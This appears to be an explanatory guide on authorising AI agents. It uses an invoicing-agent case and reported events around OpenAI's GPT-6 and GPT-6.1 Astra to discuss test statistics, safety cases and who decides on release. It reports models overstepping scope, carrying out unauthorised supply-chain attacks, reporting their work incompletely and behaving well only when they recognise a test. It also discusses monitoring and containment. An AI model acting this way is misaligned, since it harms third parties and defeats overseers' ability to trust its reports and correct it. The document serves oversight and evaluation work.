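Pell's 60 clean runs give an upper bound of 4.9% on the rate of bad runs. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce 60 clean runs less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be zero, or it could be 2%, which would mean about 20 bad runs a day for a system that handles 1,000 tasks a day.

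Bounding the failure rate at one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. At two hours each, 30,000 runs take 60,000 hours of agent time. A large developer could manage that by running many copies at once, but Pell's company probably could not.

A small test can record zero attacks even if the model would sometimes carry them out. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often three OpenAI models completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in AISI's simulations. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, but AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests. If that set had contained 50 independent runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, close to Sol's. The rise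 from Sol to Astra is much harder to attribute to chance.

Runs are also seldom independent. Suppose the team behind the 122 clean runs had only 12 tasks and tried each about ten times. If the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, the team really has 12 observations, and the bound is 22%. Usually the runs are only partly alike. A common rough correction divides the number of runs by

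1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per task and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 122 runs are worth about 43 independent ones, and the bound is 6.7%. More tasks would help this team more than more repetitions. The correction doesn't capture the dependence between agents that share a login or a folder.

Repeating a whole test until it comes out clean, with no failures, is also misleading. If the true failure rate is 1%, a set of 122 independent runs has a 29% chance of being clean. A team that tries again after each failed set, making changes that have no effect, has an 82% chance of getting a clean set within five attempts. The team should report every attempt, or test the final version on tasks it has kept back.

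The calculation is even weaker if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it does so in 98 of the 122 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 24 runs are evidence about ordinary use, and they give a bound of about 12%. The team won't usually know which 24 they are. If the model recognises every test, even 30,000 clean runs give almost no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

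Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced Astra, so the 29.2% rate could overstate or understate what Astra would do to real targets, even with the same safeguards off.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 offers two remedies when a model deliberately underperforms on tests of ability. Evaluators can find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or they can assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. The second remedy is hard to apply to tests of behaviour, because evaluators would have to assume that the model misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. The decision on lifting the limits would then have to depend entirely on containment and monitoring.

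### How a safety case connects evidence to limits

Pell can't tell from a list of test results which ones matter for her decision, but a safety case can show her. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries and say that each case is made for a given context. A case that the agent is safe in a sandbox therefore doesn't show that it is safe on the live program.

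For the invoicing agent, Pell's team could start with four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Limit the claim assumes | What happens if Pell removes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change the live program | Carys Lowe tried from the agent's account and failed | The account can propose changes but not apply them | The claim is false |
| Review catches harmful changes | Martin Szabo found all 12 faults that Lowe had planted | Szabo reviews at most six changes a day | The team needs a new trial with the real workload and reviewers |
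| The agent keeps to its task | No attempt to overstep in 60 runs | Two-hour runs with no outside connection | The bound of 4.9% no longer applies |
| Staff can stop the agent | A drill ended all its programs in 40 seconds | Somebody is on call | The team needs an automatic stop |

The second claim is weaker than it looks. Finding all 12 planted faults could still mean missing about a fifth of such faults in general, by the same calculation as for clean runs. The team can plant more faults or add automatic checks.

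Pell can use the table to strike out every claim that depends on the limits the engineers want to drop. If the remaining claims still rule out serious harm, she can drop those limits. Otherwise she needs to keep them or get new evidence.

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a similar document called a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each one with safeguards, evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk. A company might argue that the model couldn't act on its own even if it were misaligned, that it reliably follows instructions, or that its permissions leave it no way to do harm. The argument from permissions can be very strong inside a sandbox, but it is the first to fail when the model gets more tools.

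A safety case can be well organized and still wrong, because its writers usually want the project to go ahead and may not think of the way it will fail. Somebody who gains nothing from a release should look for flaws in the argument, such as a way the system could cause harm that none of the claims cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

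### A case for training and a case for release

OpenAI made that remark about its September 2026 proposal for safety cases before frontier training. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Its recommendations fall under three headings:

- **Alignment training.** Developers clean up the training tasks so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They also track how often the model recognises a test and set thresholds that block progress. Automatic graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide its plans.
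- **Containment.** Red teams attack the sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run itself. They also attack every service the model could touch, including its store of saved web pages.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically before it leads to harm. Transcripts go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

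A safety case for training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, because the model changes throughout the run. The developer can't assume that the model is aligned, so most of the argument depends on isolating it and noticing trouble early. Intermediate versions can serve as evidence, and the argument has to be rechecked at fixed points during the run. Red-teaming carries its own risk, so OpenAI requires a safety analysis of it.

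A case for release covers a finished version of the model, which is easier to test. But the developer has to account for customers who may want to do harm, harnesses it didn't write and millions of tasks. As access widens, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. The strongest part of the case for training may be that the model has no live internet connection, which is no longer true if the released model can browse. A developer that has made a successful case for training can therefore finish the model, but it still has very little justification for releasing it.

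### Four possible decisions

Pell can release the agent, release it with some limits kept, order further testing or withhold it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can similarly recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions.

An unrestricted release makes sense only if the evidence covers the actual conditions of use, including the worst users the company can reasonably expect. Pell doesn't have that evidence, because every run took place in the sandbox with trusted engineers.

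Keeping some limits lets a company use a system without claiming more than it has shown. OpenAI did this when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company then needs evidence that the remaining limits work, because the safety of the release depends on them. OpenAI said it had strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions, whether caused by misuse or misalignment, and had made the model much harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol.

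A month earlier, OpenAI had chosen further testing for the same model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). More testing is worth the delay only if the result could change the decision. A team should write down beforehand which results would lead to release and which would not, or it may keep testing until people tire of waiting.

Pell should probably keep most of the limits. Ten engineers could use the agent on new bugs, in the same sandbox and for two hours at a time, with Szabo reviewing each change. Her evidence covers most of that arrangement but not the new users and tasks, which a short trial could cover. Pell can decide later whether to give the agent access to email and the bug tracker.

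### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

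Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Overstepping and incomplete reporting make each other worse, because a user can correct an overstep that the agent admits but may never find out about one it leaves out of its report.

The model was also less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less likely to stop before it had finished, and Jain described a trade-off between this and staying within scope. An agent has to persist through obstacles to do much useful work, but persistence also gives it more occasions to look for a way round a restriction. If the two scores had been averaged, the improvement in persistence could have hidden the decline in staying within scope. A release standard should therefore set a separate minimum for staying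 within scope.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. If OpenAI ran both models under the same conditions, comparing their results is a sound use of testing, because a comparison depends less on how closely the test resembles real life than a single model's score does. Outsiders can't check how large the difference was or what standard OpenAI had set.

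AISI's 29.2% figure, which some coverage reported alongside the news of the cancellation, is for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released. It comes from tests without the standard safeguards. Still, Astra sometimes attacked targets after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. The public evidence doesn't settle why Astra met the bar and its successor didn't.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be more like a postponement. The company planned to investigate the cause of the decline while it kept refining the underlying model, and in November it described Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time. The decision concerned public release, and letting employees use the model requires a separate decision.

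### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The leadership also appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can decide without waiting for the group's advice. The board of directors can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

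These rules come from the 2025 framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI still said that the same advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw such decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could choose some of the directors. The obvious way to overrule them is through the board's ordinary authority over the chief executive. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so the details may have changed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left the decision on models that had reached a critical capability level to an "appropriate corporate governance body", such as one of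 the company's safety councils. Google's senior executives could presumably overrule such a council.

In all three companies, the people who decide are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. A board can correct for this only if it hears about a decision before the release, because reversing a release doesn't undo harm already done. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes intentions to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but these intentions don't give anyone the power to block a release.

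OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The argument is that strict safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. That is reasonable for misuse, but much less so for a model that may act on its own, because a rival's release doesn't reduce the harm OpenAI's own model could do.

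Around the beginning of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common standards to ease this pressure. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The test for the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, so for now each company would still judge whether its own safeguards were adequate.

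### Changes that require a new decision

Pell's approval would cover one version of the agent in one setting. These changes would end it:

| Change | Example | Why the old evidence falls short | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Build 4.3 replaces build 4.2 | Training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change | The behaviour tests, with 4.2 for comparison |
| New tools | The agent gets an email account | It can now affect people outside the company | The threat model, then runs with a dummy outbox |
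| New users | Contractors join the ten engineers | The tests involved only trusted staff | Misuse tests and checks on the new users |
| Changed safeguards | A classifier reports actions instead of blocking them | Some claims relied on the blocking | The tests behind every claim that mentions the classifier |

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, letting customers retrain a model or adding significant features can require a new assessment, as can publishing the weights. A minor update needs one if its capabilities rise unexpectedly. Models derived from one below the High level are normally exempt from additional safety measures. These rules save a lot of work, but they are based only on capability, and a minor update can also make a model's behavior worse. GPT-6.1 Astra, a minor update by its version number, got worse at staying within scope.

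Small changes can also add up, as Kwon and Casper's example of a system retrained daily illustrates. Pell can guard against this by comparing each new build with the last one her team fully assessed. If she compares it only with the previous build, ten acceptable changes could produce an agent very different from anything she approved.

A decision can go out of date even if the product stays the same, because somebody may publish a better harness or a new way round the safeguards. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI development, so a fixed review date should only supplement the list of changes.

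### When a test authorisation expires

The agent's access ends automatically at 18:00 on 12 February, whether or not Pell has decided. If access continued until she decided, the engineers would be using the agent for ordinary work based on evidence from a sandbox, and nobody would have accepted the risk. The engineers would also have a reason to delay the decision, because a refusal would end their access.

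Some rules treat an authority's silence as permission. Article 60 of the EU AI Act can have this effect, and the proposed American AI Security Act would too. These rules protect applicants from slow officials, but Pell's company doesn't need that protection because it controls its own timetable.

The best objection to ending a test automatically is that it can hurt people who depend on the system. A hospital that lets a scheduling agent run its appointments, for example, would have trouble if the agent were switched off on a Friday evening. But that hospital has already deployed the agent, and it should have made that decision while the test was still running. If staff need more time for real testing, the risk owner can sign a short extension before the end date, giving a reason and a new date. She should also plan how people will do the work if she refuses the extension.

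The invoicing company can manage a delay because its engineers have been fixing new bugs themselves throughout the test. If Pell takes another week to read the results, they will keep doing so.
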